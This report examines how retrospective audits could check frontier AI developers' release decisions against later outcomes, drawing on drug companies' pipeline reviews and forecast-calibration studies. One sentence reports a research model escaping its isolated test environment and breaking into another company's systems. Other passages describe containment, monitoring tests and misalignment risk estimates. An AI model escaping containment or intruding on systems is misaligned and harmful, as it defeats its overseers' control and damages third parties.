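# Checking AI developers' release decisions against what happened afterwards

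## How release decisions are made and what an audit of them compares

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what is currently possible. Before the company lets people use a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, write an assessment of the risk, and send it to someone senior enough to approve or refuse the release. The recorded choice to release, restrict, delay or withhold the model is a *release decision*. The term also covers decisions about wide use inside the company, where a model may have access to source code and internal systems before any customer uses it.

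A *risk estimate* is what the developer believed, at the time of the decision, about how likely or how bad a harmful outcome would be, whether expressed in numbers or words. A *retrospective audit* compares past risk estimates and decisions with later outcomes, using rules that the auditors set before looking at those outcomes. Developers make the same kind of judgment every few months, with a large financial incentive to reach one answer. An audit is the most direct way to learn whether those judgments are good.

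### From the tests to a signature

Most large developers work under a safety framework, a published policy in which the company names the capabilities that worry it and commits to certain precautions if a model has them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. The evaluation nonprofit METR compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements it lists include timetables for testing, conditions for halting development, and an intention to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. That intention matters for an audit because the risk estimate will be too low if testers fail to draw out an ability the model has.

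The framework uses thresholds to turn test results into a decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

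A developer can still release a model that crosses a threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days, with stronger safeguards. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, and that argument contains the actual risk estimate.

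OpenAI has since described the path to release as a series of stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, gives a detailed account of it. To move from one stage to the next, a model has to pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards:

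- During research the model stays in an isolated environment without internet access, because OpenAI does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself.
- Before employees use it for real work, staff test its alignment and how easily they can monitor it, partly by replaying records of past work by Codex, the company's coding agent. Once in use, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.
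- Before public release come further safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders. OpenAI then publishes a *system card*, the document that reports a model's safety tests and the judgment drawn from them.

If the evidence is insufficient at any point, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. A single model therefore goes through at least two release decisions, on different dates and with different evidence, and an auditor who looks only at the public launch will miss the earlier one. Some harm occurs before any release decision. OpenAI tightened its requirements after a July 2026 incident in which a research model it had no plans to release escaped its isolated environment during a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

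OpenAI has introduced safety cases alongside the reviews, a practice taken from aviation and nuclear power. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, defines them as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". The guidelines concern training runs, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. Safety cases would still be very useful to an auditor, who could check each claim in the argument against later events.

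Anthropic takes a different approach. Since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect in February, it has published Risk Reports that cover its models as a group. The current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis of any public release that is significantly more capable than anything Anthropic has already analysed. In-house experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They must also explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust,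 a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

Some of Anthropic's thresholds are precise enough to check later. The one for automated research is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace for reasons that plausibly include automation. The risk estimates are vaguer. The contents pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". An auditor would need to know whether "very unlikely" means one chance in twenty or one in two thousand.

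Sometimes the public record contains no estimate. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the policy committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. By mid-September OpenAI had published no tiers for the major models it had released since. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, called this a breach of California law. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had published assessments under its older framework, but according to the Midas Project that framework does not cover loss of control.

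The frameworks that guide release decisions also change. In August 2026, OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, which largely dates from December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. An auditor therefore has to judge each decision by the version in force at the time.

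### Three questions about one decision

An auditor who has the estimate, the decision and the outcome can ask whether the estimate was accurate, whether the decision was reasonable given that estimate, and whether the developer's interest in releasing biased the estimate. People often confuse these questions, usually by working backwards from the outcome.

A hypothetical developer has a rule that it will release a model only if the estimated chance of a serious incident in the next six months is below 5%. These six months are the *observation window*, the fixed period in which outcomes count. The table shows what happens when the developer releases one model at an estimated 2% and, against its rule, another at an estimated 20%. The frequencies are those expected if both estimates are correct.

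| | No serious incident | Serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| **Release at 2%, within the rule** | Good decision that ends well: 49 times in 50 | Good decision that ends badly: 1 time in 50 |
| **Release at 20%, against the rule** | Bad decision that ends well: 4 times in 5 | Bad decision that ends badly: 1 time in 5 |

Most reckless releases cause no serious harm. If a reckless release has a 20% chance of causing an incident within six months, an auditor who graded by results alone would pass four out of five such releases, and would occasionally fail a careful team that had bad luck. An incident is ten times as likely when the true risk is 20% as when it is 2%, so it should make the auditor suspicious of a 2% estimate. Six months without an incident is only weak evidence for that estimate, because it is nearly as likely at a 20% risk (80%) as at a 2% risk (98%).

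Accuracy therefore has to be judged mostly across many estimates. If the developer released fifty models, each with an estimated 2% chance of leading to a serious incident, about one should lead to one. If five did, the estimates were probably too low, even though each decision was reasonable given the estimate the approver had. The count doesn't show why the estimates were low. The tests may have missed something, or the staff's desire to ship may have biased the estimates.

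Checking only whether a release decision was reasonable given the company's estimate is a weak test, because a company can always pass it by writing down low estimates.

Outside reviewers already examine some of these estimates, but mostly before anyone can know the outcome. METR examined Anthropic's February 2026 argument that the risk from automated research was very low, and in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion. That is a finding about the quality of an argument, and the risk may well have been very low all the same. On the next Risk Report, in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.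 (OpenAI has begun to admit outside assessors as well, under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.)

The August Risk Report contains a case closer to a retrospective audit. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The discovery showed that the earlier rating had rested on a false belief about the safeguards, but not that anyone had wanted to believe it.

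Anthropic's policy requires some review of past decisions. If the company starts using certain models internally between Risk Reports, the next report must discuss how it made those decisions and "whether they appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". This wording is poor, because new information helps show whether the estimate was accurate, while the reasonableness of the decision depends on what people knew when they made it. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review of its compliance with the policy, but limits it to procedure, "not substantive outcomes".

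### How estimates go wrong

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to each of forty events should see about four of them happen. If twelve happen, the forecaster is badly calibrated.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If three of a developer's last twenty releases led to a serious incident, the base rate is 15%. A team that estimates a 1% risk for the next release may be right, but it should be able to explain how that release differs from the earlier ones.

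*Optimism bias* is a systematic tendency to expect better results than occur, whatever the cause. An engineering group has it if it plans ten projects at six months each and they take nine months on average. This can happen even if nobody in the group benefited from the short schedules, for example because they forgot how often things break.

A *motivated estimate* is one that has been shifted by the estimator's interest in a particular decision, whether or not the estimator realizes it. Suppose two teams read the same test results, and the team whose bonus depends on the launch puts the risk at 2% while a team with no stake puts it at 6%. The gap is a reason to suspect motivation but doesn't prove it, since the launch team may also know the model better. Motivation can also raise an estimate, as when a safety team overstates the risk because it wants a larger budget. Motivated estimates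 are only one possible source of optimism bias, so finding that bias in an audit doesn't show that the estimates were motivated.

Auditors are prone to *hindsight bias*, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it. For example, a reviewer who would have put the chance of an incident at 5% beforehand might read the file afterwards, find one email expressing concern among hundreds, and decide that anyone competent would have said 40%. This bias is the main reason to set an audit's rules before looking at the outcomes.

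### Why drug development is the comparison

Pharmaceutical companies have faced a similar problem for decades. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests it on a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to look for side effects and find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 tests it on patients, typically up to a few hundred, for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the standard treatment in a much larger group, often thousands, and if the results are good, the company applies to a regulator for approval. Between phases, the company holds a meeting, called a go/no-go gate, to decide whether to pay for the next trial. The people at the meeting usually see a *probability of technical success*, the company's estimate of the chance that the project will pass its next phase or reach approval.

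Drug companies' decisions about whether to go ahead with a trial provide nearly everything an audit needs. The same company makes this kind of decision many times and writes down an estimate before each one, and a few years later the trial has either met its goal or not. The project team also usually wants to go ahead, much as a model's developers want a launch. Several drug companies have reviewed their own past decisions and published what they found.

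The drug comparison also shares a defect with the AI case, because nobody learns whether a dropped drug would have worked or what a withheld model would have done if released. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new advanced models. The pause may have been wise or needless, and later events will only partly show which.

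The analogy is weaker in other respects. There are far more drug projects than major AI releases. If a company gives each of fifty projects a 60% chance of success, it should expect about thirty successes, and if it gets twenty, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A frontier AI developer may have only five major releases to examine. If each carried a 2% risk of a serious incident, the chance of having no incidents would be about 90%. If each carried a 10% risk, it would still be about 59%. Five releases without a serious incident therefore can't show whether a developer's 2% estimate was accurate or five times too low.

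American AI developers approve their own models for release, whereas a drug company must also convince an outside regulator, which examines the trial data and can refuse the product. The California law at issue in the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the companies decide what rules it contains.

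The last difference is that a drug team estimates the chance of success, which a trial is designed to detect, while an AI developer estimates the chance of harm. That harm may be rare, may go unseen, and may fall on people who never used the model. Over-optimism therefore makes the drug team's estimate too high and the AI developer's too low. A drug company that is too optimistic about a compound pays for the failed trial itself, which gives it a reason to go back and check its estimates, whereas many of the consequences of an AI developer underestimating a harm may fall on others.

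## What drug companies found when they reviewed their own pipelines

AstraZeneca and Pfizer both published reviews of their research after a run of failures, and both later reported that their success rates had risen severalfold. Eli Lilly's case is closer to a retrospective audit, because the company recorded the probability of success its staff gave each project, and two authors evaluated those numbers decades later. The AstraZeneca and Pfizer reviews provide useful evidence about why projects fail, but much less about whether anyone's estimates were too optimistic.

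### AstraZeneca: more projects, more late failures

In 2014 AstraZeneca published a review of its small-molecule projects (conventional chemical drugs, as opposed to antibodies or vaccines) from 2005 to 2010. The reviewers followed the projects over time and identified the five technical factors that they judged had mattered most to success, known as the five Rs. A project needs the right target, meaning a protein or other molecule that drives the disease. The drug has to reach the right tissue, have the right safety profile, go to the right patients and have the right commercial potential. The reviewers added a sixth factor, the right culture, because the other five don't help unless people act on them.

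AstraZeneca changed its research strategy in 2011, and the reviewers wrote in 2014 that it was too early to show whether the framework had improved anything. According to a follow-up published in January 2018, the share of projects that succeeded from the choice of a candidate drug to the end of phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. The company attributed the increase partly to better science, such as improved safety testing and stronger evidence for its targets, and partly to a culture of "truth seeking" in which decisions became more rigorous and quantitative.

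The finding most relevant to optimism is that AstraZeneca had been moving more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, and that those compounds then failed at a higher rate, according to *R is for readout* (2018) in the trade publication BioCentury. The main reasons for the failures were poor safety, weak evidence for the target, no proof that the drug was acting on that target, and badly chosen patients.

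AstraZeneca's failure rates could mean that project teams were too hopeful and the people at the go/no-go gates believed them, or that the company judged the odds correctly and chose to run many projects that were unlikely to succeed. To tell which, a reviewer needs the probability that the team wrote down at each gate.

The 19% figure also can't describe what happened to a single group of drugs. Clinical development takes eight to ten years from the first human dose to approval, according to *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025), so hardly any compound chosen in 2012 could have finished phase III by 2016. The figure must combine newer compounds passing through the early stages with older ones finishing the late stages.

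Even so, 19% is high for the industry. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* gives two sets of industry success rates for roughly the same stretch of development. Multiplying the rates for each stage, from the start of preclinical safety testing to the end of phase III, gives 5.4% for one set and 8.8% for the other. AstraZeneca therefore started somewhat below the industry average and ended at two to four times that average, although the company and industry figures don't cover exactly the same dates.

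### Pfizer: trials that couldn't settle the question

Pfizer's first review was narrower and more instructive for an auditor. In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues (2012) examined phase II decisions on 44 of the company's programmes. *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* dates these decisions to 2005–2009. Most failures happened because the drug didn't work. In 43% of cases, however, the reviewers could not tell whether the trial had adequately tested the mechanism, the biological idea behind the drug.

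Suppose a company believes that blocking a certain protein will relieve arthritis. It runs a trial and the patients don't improve. The idea may be wrong, or too little of the drug may have reached the joints to block the protein. Morgan and colleagues argued that to tell which, a company needs evidence that the drug reached the site of action, that it bound to its target, and that the binding had the expected biological effect. They called these the "three pillars of survival" and found that they affected a compound's chance of getting through phase II.

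If nobody collected that evidence, someone checking the original prediction years later would have to mark it "unresolved", even though the trial had a clear result. AI developers face the same problem when a model causes no known harm for six months but nobody was looking for the harm in question.

*Reviving an R&D pipeline* (Dolsten, Fernando and colleagues, 2021) described early signs of a turnaround at Pfizer in phase II. *Achieving end-to-end success in the clinic* (Fernando, Menon and colleagues, 2022) reported that the company's clinical success rate rose from 2% in 2010 to 21% by the end of 2020, compared with about 11% for its peers. Fernando and colleagues credited much of this to a method called Signs of Clinical Activity, which they said had led to better decisions, along with changes in the biology Pfizer pursued and the types of drug it made.

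Fierce Biotech's *Pfizer reports big jump in clinical trial success rate* has the figures for each phase, which make it possible to see where the increase came from:

| | Through 2015 | Through 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 48% | 48% |
| Phase II | 15% | 52% |
| Phase III | 70% | 85% |
| All three multiplied together | 5% | 21% |

The products of the phase success rates match Pfizer's published overall rates for the two dates. As with AstraZeneca, the 21% combines separate phase rates and is not the approval rate of any one group of drugs. The improvement came overwhelmingly from phase II. If the phase II rate had stayed at 15% while phase III improved as it did, the 2020 figure would have been 6%.

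The phase I row shows that the share of Pfizer's compounds getting past phase I stayed at 48%, which is hard to reconcile with one popular account of what the company did. Schuhmacher and colleagues use Signs of Clinical Activity as their example of a strategy in which a company tests many compounds in phase I and drops the unpromising ones early. If Pfizer had become stricter after phase I, we would expect that share to fall. The compounds entering phase I may have improved enough to offset stricter selection, but the published rates can't confirm that.

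The timing is also odd, because Pfizer had reported a success rate of 9% through 2019 and the figure more than doubled in a year. Decision-making does not improve that fast in a company whose programmes last a decade. Pfizer (2025) bases its current measure on rolling three-year and five-year groups of projects, so the figure can jump when a bad year drops out as well as when a good one comes in.

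### Why a better success rate doesn't mean better estimates

In *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, the consultants Roland, Fox and Baker warn against confusing success rates with probabilities of success. A success rate is the share of projects that advanced, and it can rise without the company's predictions becoming more accurate.

For example, a company might start twenty projects, give each a 60% chance of success, and have four succeed. It might then move to easier diseases and start another twenty. A second company might work only on hard diseases and know that they are hard.

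| | Average estimate | Projects that succeed | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company, original projects | 60% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 40 points |
| First company, easier diseases | 80% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 40 points |
| Second company, hard diseases | 20% | 4 of 20 (20%) | None |

The first company has doubled its success rate, which would look good if published, but its staff are as over-optimistic as before. The second company has half the first's success rate, but on this evidence its calibration is excellent.

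The two measures are somewhat related. If a company gets better at telling its strong projects from its weak ones and drops the weak ones, its success rate will rise, so a rising rate is some evidence of better sorting. But a team can rank its projects perfectly and still estimate every project's chance of success at double the true figure, and the size of the estimate matters a great deal for a release decision. A developer that correctly ranks its models from safest to most dangerous, but underestimates the risk of all of them by a factor of five, will still release models it should have held back.

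Another weakness of single-phase success rates is that the company partly controls them, since a drug "succeeds" in phase II when the company moves it forward. Roland and colleagues give an example with success rates of 45%, 38% and 65% in the three phases, or 11% overall. The company then relaxes its standards in the first two phases. Their success rates rise to 60% and 40%, and years later the phase III rate falls to 50% as the weaker drugs fail there. The overall rate rises to 12%, but the cost of each approved drug also rises, from $2.8 billion to $2.9 billion.

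Pfizer's phase III success rate rose alongside its phase II rate, which is some evidence that this didn't happen there. The evidence is not conclusive, because many of the drugs that finished phase III by 2020 had passed phase II years earlier, under the old standards. The newer drugs' phase III results after 2020 are a better test. In 2025 Pfizer still claimed a success rate in the top quarter of its peers, which is mildly reassuring, although the figure is the company's own.

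Unfinished projects can also distort the count. The industry benchmark in *Trends in clinical success rates and therapeutic focus* includes only drugs that have left a phase, either by advancing or by being dropped. Suppose a company has twenty drugs in phase II, advances six, drops four and leaves ten undecided. Its success rate is 60%, but if it eventually drops all ten, the true rate was 30%. A company that puts off dropping failed drugs will therefore look more successful under this method until it drops them.

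### Other explanations for the improvement

Pfizer ended its neuroscience discovery programme in 2018, and Fierce Biotech pointed out that leaving such a difficult field would have affected the company's numbers. Drugs for the brain fail more often than average. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* puts the chance of approval at 6.2% for psychiatric drugs, compared with 9.6% for all drugs, and the phase II success rate at 24%, compared with 30.7%.

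But the effect is too small to explain what Pfizer reported. If a fifth of its phase II projects had been in neuroscience and all of them had failed, removing them would have raised the phase II success rate from 15% to about 19%. To reach 52% just by removing failures, Pfizer would have had to remove 71% of its projects. Pharmaceutical Technology reported that the company had more than 140 products in development and that leaving neuroscience had only a small effect on the mix of diseases it worked on.

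Easier targets are a more serious possibility, particularly for AstraZeneca. BioCentury credited the company for publishing its figures but noted that they covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug. A target that other companies have already drugged is less risky than a new one. BioCentury thought the better test of the five Rs would be how they worked on novel biology. Pfizer has a partial answer to the same charge. Fernando and colleagues report that 75% of its approvals between 2016 and 2020 had at least one designation that regulators use to speed up promising drugs. That suggests the drugs were important but doesn't show that they were hard to develop.

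Both companies also measured their progress from a low point. After a few unusually bad years, a firm will probably do better even if it changes nothing, because some of the bad results were due to bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The whole industry was doing badly at the time. *Phase II failures* reports that the phase II success rate across 16 companies fell from 28% in 2006–2007 to 18% in 2008–2009, in the middle of AstraZeneca's baseline period and just before Pfizer's.

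How much of Pfizer's gain could this explain? The industry average for phase II in Fierce Biotech's report was 29%. A return from 15% to 29% would account for 14 of the 37 percentage points, and the other 23 need a different explanation. A general improvement across the industry doesn't provide one, since Endpoints News' *PhI may still be a killing field of failure* reported that phase II success at 30 companies edged up only slightly between 2010 and 2018. (Phase III success rose substantially across the industry, so Pfizer's better phase III results may owe little to anything Pfizer did.)

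Luck could still have exaggerated the gain. Pfizer's 2012 review covered 44 phase II decisions over five years, or about nine a year. If the 52% is based on three years of decisions at a similar pace, it represents about 13 successes in 25 attempts. A company with a true success rate of 29% would do that well only about 1.3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 40% would do so about 15% of the time. So Pfizer very probably did improve, but perhaps by a good deal less than reported.

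The cause is harder to establish, because Pfizer changed so much at once. Its head of research, Mikael Dolsten, told the journalist Asher Mullard that the company had narrowed its focus to five disease areas, halved the number of drugs in trials and moved beyond small molecules. Any of these changes could have raised the success rate even if project teams were no more realistic than before. AstraZeneca also changed its targets, chemistry, safety tests and culture together. Neither company had a comparison group of projects run the old way.

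The companies also wrote these reviews themselves. Everyone who wrote AstraZeneca's two papers was an employee and shareholder, and Dolsten, who ran Pfizer's research, co-wrote both papers on its recovery. The numbers may still be accurate, but people with an interest in the turnaround chose the start date, the measure and the explanation. A company whose reforms failed has little reason to publish a follow-up, so the published cases are likely to be the flattering ones.

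David Shaywitz, who writes about the drug industry, thinks this sort of story does real damage. In *What If You Can't Pick Winners in R&D?* (2024), he argues that companies underestimate the role of luck in their successes, draw "lessons learned" from them, and impose those lessons on later projects. To know whether a trait causes success, one has to check how often it also appears among the failures. AstraZeneca's 2014 review does fairly well by this standard because it examined failures too. But its reviewers knew how each project had ended, and hindsight bias makes the evidence for a drug's target look weaker once the drug has failed.

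### How the companies look from outside

Schuhmacher and colleagues used a public register of clinical trials and American drug approvals, rather than companies' own figures, to study 18 large companies from 2006 to 2022. For each company they divided the number of new drugs approved by the number of active ingredients it had tested in people. One author worked at Novartis, one of the 18, but none worked at the three companies discussed here.

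| | Ingredients tested | New drugs approved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 129 | 17 | 13.2% |
| Pfizer | 234 | 27 | 11.5% |
| Eli Lilly | 108 | 12 | 11.1% |
| All 18 companies | 2,092 | 274 | 13.1% |

The study's headline average of 14.3% gives every company equal weight, while the 13.1% in the table is total approvals divided by total ingredients. Company rates range from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Lilly are close enough to the average for chance to explain the difference.

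These figures cast some doubt on a tenfold improvement, but they don't refute it, because they are averages over 17 years and an average can hide a change. Pfizer got 27 approvals from 234 ingredients. It would have got the same number with a success rate of 11.5% throughout, or with 2% for half of the ingredients and 21% for the other half. Telling which happened would require following drugs by the year they entered trials.

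The method also counts only a drug's first approval, so a company that spends heavily on finding new uses for an existing drug gets no credit for them. AbbVie ranks last in the study even though it sold Humira, which had twelve approved uses and earned nearly $200 billion. Drugs already in trials in 2006, or still in trials in 2022, also make the ratio less accurate.

The choice of benchmark turns out to matter almost as much as the company's own performance. Schuhmacher and colleagues list earlier estimates of the chance that a drug entering phase I will be approved:

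- 7.9%, for 1,779 companies between 2011 and 2020
- 10.4%, for 835 companies, most of them biotechnology firms, between 2003 and 2011
- 10.8%, for 14 major companies between 2018 and 2022
- 26.1%, for cancer drugs from the top 20 companies between 1990 and 2005, a result that later studies did not confirm

A project team that wants to defend a 20% estimate of a drug's chance of success can find a base rate to support it, and so can a sceptic who thinks even 8% is too high. Auditors therefore have to choose the comparison group before anyone sees the results, or each side will pick one that supports its own estimate.

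### Eli Lilly kept the predictions

Lilly was recording its estimates systematically by 2004. *Using Project Management Information Systems (PMIS) To Improve R&D Portfolio Decisions* (Hynes, 2004), a presentation by a director at the company, described how Lilly assessed every project in its portfolio by the same methods. Each project got a probability of technical success, a market valuation, an expected development time and an estimate of the resources it would need. Senior managers used these to choose projects and set priorities, and Lilly stored the probabilities in a central database.

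This gave Lilly numerical estimates produced in the same way for every project, so a 30% in one disease area was at least meant to be comparable with a 30% in another. An auditor of AI release decisions would usually lack both the numbers and the consistent method. Hynes's slides include reports that compare planned with actual spending, but list none that compare predicted with actual success, although the database held the predictions and the trials would supply the outcomes.

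That comparison came much later. *Probability Assessments to Support Portfolio Management at Eli Lilly* (Persinger and Andersen, 2025) describes the company's approach and an evaluation of 26 years of its probability assessments. The article appeared in the International Institute of Forecasters' *FORESIGHT Issue 76*, whose subject tags include forecast accuracy and the Brier score. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. If a project fails, an 80% forecast of success scores 0.64 and a 20% forecast scores 0.04.

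The article's public abstract gives no results, so it isn't evidence that Lilly's forecasts were good or that they improved. It does show that a large company can keep its probability estimates for 25 years and then evaluate them. Lilly's 11.1% success rate in the outside benchmark doesn't measure the quality of those estimates. If Lilly's staff had given their drugs an average chance of 11%, their forecasts would have been accurate on average, even though the company's success rate was ordinary.

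Shaywitz doubts that estimating probabilities of technical success is worthwhile. He calls the estimates "falsely precise" and says they tend to provide comfort instead of insight. As evidence, he points to drugs whose value their buyers missed. Merck acquired the cancer drug pembrolizumab when it bought Schering-Plough and had no idea that the drug would be a blockbuster. Millennium attributed no value to bortezomib, another cancer drug, when it bought the firm developing it.

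These stories show how hard it is to predict a blockbuster, but they are weak evidence against the probabilities. Shaywitz picked his cases by their outcome, which is the mistake he criticises in others. If a company correctly gives each of a hundred drugs a 5% chance, about five will succeed, and each of those five will look like a drug the company foolishly underrated. A record like Lilly's can be used to check whether the estimates are falsely precise, because it allows them to be compared with the outcomes of all hundred drugs.

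A harder problem, which Shaywitz notes in the same article, is that the people running a drug project, unlike gamblers at a roulette wheel, can change the result by finding a better dose or a more suitable group of patients. A project given a high probability of success may therefore attract more money and better staff, and succeed partly because of them. The estimate would then look accurate because the company acted on it. For AI the effect can be the opposite. If a developer rates a model as dangerous and adds safeguards, and the harm doesn't happen, the original warning looks like a false alarm. An auditor therefore has to know whether the estimate described the risk before or after the safeguards were added.

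Lilly's head of research, Daniel Skovronsky, has also described something close to motivated judgment. According to Shaywitz, he said that Lilly and other companies used to advance programmes with shaky data because the programmes filled an identified commercial need. These programmes generally failed in later, more expensive trials, and Skovronsky has worked to get rid of them. His account doesn't make clear whether teams inflated the probabilities of success or managers saw low estimates and went ahead anyway. Lilly's records could help settle this. If the programmes that filled a commercial need had estimates of 50% but succeeded 20% of the time, while the company's other programmes did about as well as predicted, the inflated estimates would be concentrated in the programmes under commercial pressure. If the estimates for those programmes had been 20% all along, the forecasts were accurate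 and managers went ahead despite them.

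## Which review practices reduced over-optimism in drug development

Drug companies have tried many ways of making their project reviews more realistic, but very little direct evidence shows that any of them work. A proper test would compare a company's forecasts with the outcomes, change how the company reviews projects, and then repeat the comparison. None of the studies below did this. *Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) comes closest. It followed companies before and after they changed what they paid managers for, but it measured how often projects succeeded, not how often anyone had expected them to. For the other practices, researchers have mostly shown that a bias exists, and the benefit of correcting it is an inference.

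### Scoring forecasts and returning the scores

In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) measured how far the people running trials overestimate their chances. They asked the lead researchers of 4,443 newly registered trials for the probability of three events: a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, full recruitment of patients, and closure by the planned date. They received 740 replies, each about a single trial. By 2019 they could check the main result of 104 trials, recruitment in 281 and the closing date of 536.

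| | Trials | Mean forecast | Actual frequency | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 16 points |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 36 points |
| On-time closure | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 59 points |

Some investigators were more confident than their trial design could justify. A trial with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size its designers assumed, so even someone certain that the treatment works that well should rarely put the chance of success above 80%. Yet 23 of the 104 investigators put it at 90% or more.

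The two larger gaps partly reflect strict scoring. A trial that enrolled 99 of a planned 100 patients counted as a failure, as did one that closed a day late. An investigator who forecast 90% may have meant a 90% chance of coming close. The sample also differs from a drug company's project team. Only one in six investigators replied, nobody paid them to be accurate, and 78% of the 104 trials had only non-commercial sponsors. Because each investigator made forecasts for one trial, the results can show how well calibrated the group was, but not which individuals were badly calibrated. Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that some investigators gave higher forecasts than they privately believed because they wanted to project confidence.

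Benjamin and colleagues scored these forecasts once, but didn't send investigators their scores and check whether their next forecasts were better. The study therefore shows the size of the bias but not whether feedback corrects it. Eli Lilly's evaluation of its own forecasts might show whether feedback helps, but the public abstract doesn't.

Some evidence suggests that feedback would help. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process*, studied the Canadian Innovation Centre, which assessed inventions for a fee. Its analysts learned the outcomes of their past assessments mainly from newspaper cuttings, which are a poor source of information about failures. Åstebro and Koehler blame the analysts' poor calibration partly on this lack of systematic feedback. They also cite earlier research suggesting that forecasters improve most when they learn which features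 of a case were associated with success. A project team told only that its Brier score was 0.38 would probably learn less than one told that its projects without evidence of target binding had failed twice as often as the others.

### Starting from base rates

The Canadian analysts were good at their job in one respect. They rated each idea on 37 features, spent five to seven hours on it, discussed it at a group meeting and gave it a grade. Of 559 ideas from 1989 to 1993, 60 reached the market, and the grades put them in the right order:

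| Grade | Ideas | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A: recommended | 28 | 71% |
| B: may go forward, but needs more data | 38 | 24% |
| C: go forward, modest returns likely | 82 | 20% |
| D: doubtful | 341 | 4% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% |

The forecasts were too high overall. If grades A to C count as predictions of success, the analysts predicted 148 successes and got 45. Åstebro and Koehler argue that the analysts compared each idea with a few similar ones from their files and neglected how rarely ideas in general succeed. The analysts seem to have had a reasonable idea of this base rate but not used it when grading individual inventions. The senior analyst said the centre expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed, and the true figure was 11%.

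The size of this miscalibration is uncertain, because the analysts never gave probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an analyst would give an idea one of the top three grades, and treated its output as the analyst's forecast of success. But an analyst could sensibly recommend an idea with a 20% chance of reaching the market if the payoff were large enough.

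The centre first received data on its base rates in 1997. Its analysts graded ideas from 1994 to 2001 more harshly than earlier ones, giving 16% of them one of the top three grades, compared with 26% before. Their overall accuracy rose slightly, from 79% to 81%, but they became worse at recognising ideas that would succeed. The published grades imply that they recommended only 14 of the 40 ideas that succeeded in the later period, compared with 45 of 60 before. A company that judged its reviewers only by how many failures they let through would have called this an improvement. The base-rate data may have had nothing to do with these changes, because the later period began three years before the centre received it.

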